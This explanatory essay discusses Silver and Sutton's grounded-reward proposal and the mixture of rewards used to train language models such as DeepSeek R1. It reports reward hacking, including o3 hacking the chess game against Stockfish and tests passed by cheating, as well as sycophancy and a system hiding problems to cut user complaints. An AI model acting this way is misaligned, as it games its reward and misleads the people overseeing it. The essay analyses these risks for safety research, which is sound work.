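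Silver and Sutton object to human feedback because people give it before seeing the results. An expert who rates a cake recipe by reading it has to guess how the cake will taste. If the expert underrates an unusual recipe, the system learns to avoid it, even if the cake would have been good. Silver and Sutton call this prejudgement. They want to use grounded rewards instead, which depend on consequences, such as whether someone who ate the cake enjoyed it.

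Human feedback does limit what a system can learn, but the limit is higher than they suggest when they write that systems trained this way cannot go beyond human knowledge. Ibarz and colleagues used human comparisons and demonstrations to train policies that scored above human level in Pong and Enduro. This was possible because people can recognise good play that they couldn't produce themselves. The limit is set by what people can recognise, and they are much worse at recognising a good research plan than a good rally in Pong.

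Silver and Sutton accept that a system maximising a single fixed measure would be hard to steer, so they propose adjusting the reward through learning at two levels. At the lower level, the system maximises a reward made up of measurements from the world. At the upper level, the user's feedback changes which measurements count and by how much. For someone who wants to get fitter, the reward might start as a mixture of steps taken, hours slept and resting heart rate. If the system raises the step count by urging late-night walks and the user complains of tiredness, the reward shifts towards sleep. A little human feedback could direct a large amount of independent learning.

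They expect this arrangement to correct mistakes gradually. In their example, a system is told to make paperclips, and signs of human concern change its reward before it uses up the Earth's resources. They also think that slow real-world experiments, such as drug trials, may limit how fast such systems improve. They don't claim that this guarantees perfect alignment, and they concede that systems which act alone for long periods give people fewer chances to step in and may be harder to interpret.

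Several findings from safety research are reasons to doubt that the proposal is a complete safeguard. Silver and Sutton's possible rewards include profit, exam results and likes, which are all proxies for what people want. A tutor rewarded for exam results could drill a pupil in past questions without teaching much Spanish. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's work supports revising the reward at intervals, but a system that works alone for months may change the world faster than people can respond.

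The upper-level feedback can itself become a target. Silver and Sutton note that their arrangement can be seen as maximising user feedback overall, and a system can reduce complaints by hiding a problem as well as by solving it. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o illustrates the risk of training on user feedback, though Silver and Sutton could fairly reply that those users were rating replies, not their consequences. Waiting for consequences corrects short-sighted approval, but it means crediting an assistant's earlier actions with how a user feels months later. Farquhar and colleagues removed this kind of credit in MONA, and restoring it brings back the incentive for multi-step reward hacking.

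Silver has since founded a company to pursue the idea. Sequoia Capital, which invested in the company, writes in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that the company trains systems by reinforcement learning with no human data. Most developers of language models have combined human data with learning from results.

### The mixture of signals in 2026

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, sort the rewards used for language models into three groups. Some come from reward models trained on preferences, others from rules and automatic checks, and others from a language model that grades answers directly. All three can appear in the training of one model, though outsiders can't say how much each contributes to the leading commercial models. In R1's final round, the reward was a sum:

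reward = reasoning reward + general reward + language reward

Automatic checks supplied the reasoning reward, and reward models supplied most of the general reward. DeepSeek also used a language model when preparing examples for the model to imitate. It compared some solutions with reference answers where a simple program couldn't do so reliably.

The preferences in such a mixture need not come from people. DeepSeek trained its helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers, and its own V3 model chose the better answer in each pair. The researchers had V3 judge each pair four times, with the answers in random order, and kept only pairs with a clear preference. They also balanced the lengths of the winning and losing answers so that the reward model wouldn't learn to favour long ones. Yang and colleagues describe another project in which an earlier version of the model being trained supplied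 the preferences.

The three kinds of reward usually arrive at the end of an answer, and developers commonly set the discount factor γ to 1, so the first word gets as much credit for the result as the last. In R1-Zero's training, every part of an answer shared the same advantage, so a muddled step in a correct solution was reinforced as strongly as the step that solved the problem. Rewards for individual steps would be more precise, but they bring back the cost of labelling, and Yang and colleagues cite evidence that automatically estimated step labels are often worse than human ones.

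### When the score is the goal

The case for free learning is strongest in Go, where a win is what the designers want, because in most other tasks the score leaves out part of what they want.

| Task | What earns the reward | What the reward can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Go | Winning under the rules | Nothing the designers want from a game |
| Formal proof | A proof that the checker accepts | Whether the formal statement means what people intended |
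| Mathematics with an answer key | The right final answer | Faulty reasoning |
| Software | Passing the tests | Any fault or cheat that the tests don't detect |
| Advice | A favourable rating | Errors that the rater doesn't notice |

AlphaGo Zero had a further advantage because it could only place a stone or pass. Winning is also the goal in chess, but o3 hacked the game in most of its runs against Stockfish when it had access to the computer running the game. Free search is therefore safe only if the score matches the goal and the system can't get the score without doing the task.

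The claim that imitation limits performance applies to software as well as to Go. A programmer's examples may omit the fastest method, and a system rewarded for results might find it. The arguments about price and speed also apply, as long as the tests run quickly.

A longer search may also find a flaw in the tests, so the claim that more search only improves the result does not carry over. The formula used for R1-Zero makes this worse. If one of 16 answers passes by cheating and the rest fail, the cheating answer receives the same large push, about 3.9, as a rare correct solution would.

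Automatic tests are only partly free of human taste. A test applies its standard consistently, but people or models chose that standard and may have left out something that users care about. R1-Zero mixed languages in its output, which was a mild case because any reader could see the problem and DeepSeek could measure it with a simple count. A hidden security flaw in a program that passes every test is much harder to notice.

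Guo and colleagues make a similar distinction. They expect machines to surpass people at any task that a program can check reliably, but regard large-scale reinforcement learning on other tasks as an unsolved problem. For tasks without a reliable check, they used examples prepared by people and limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps.
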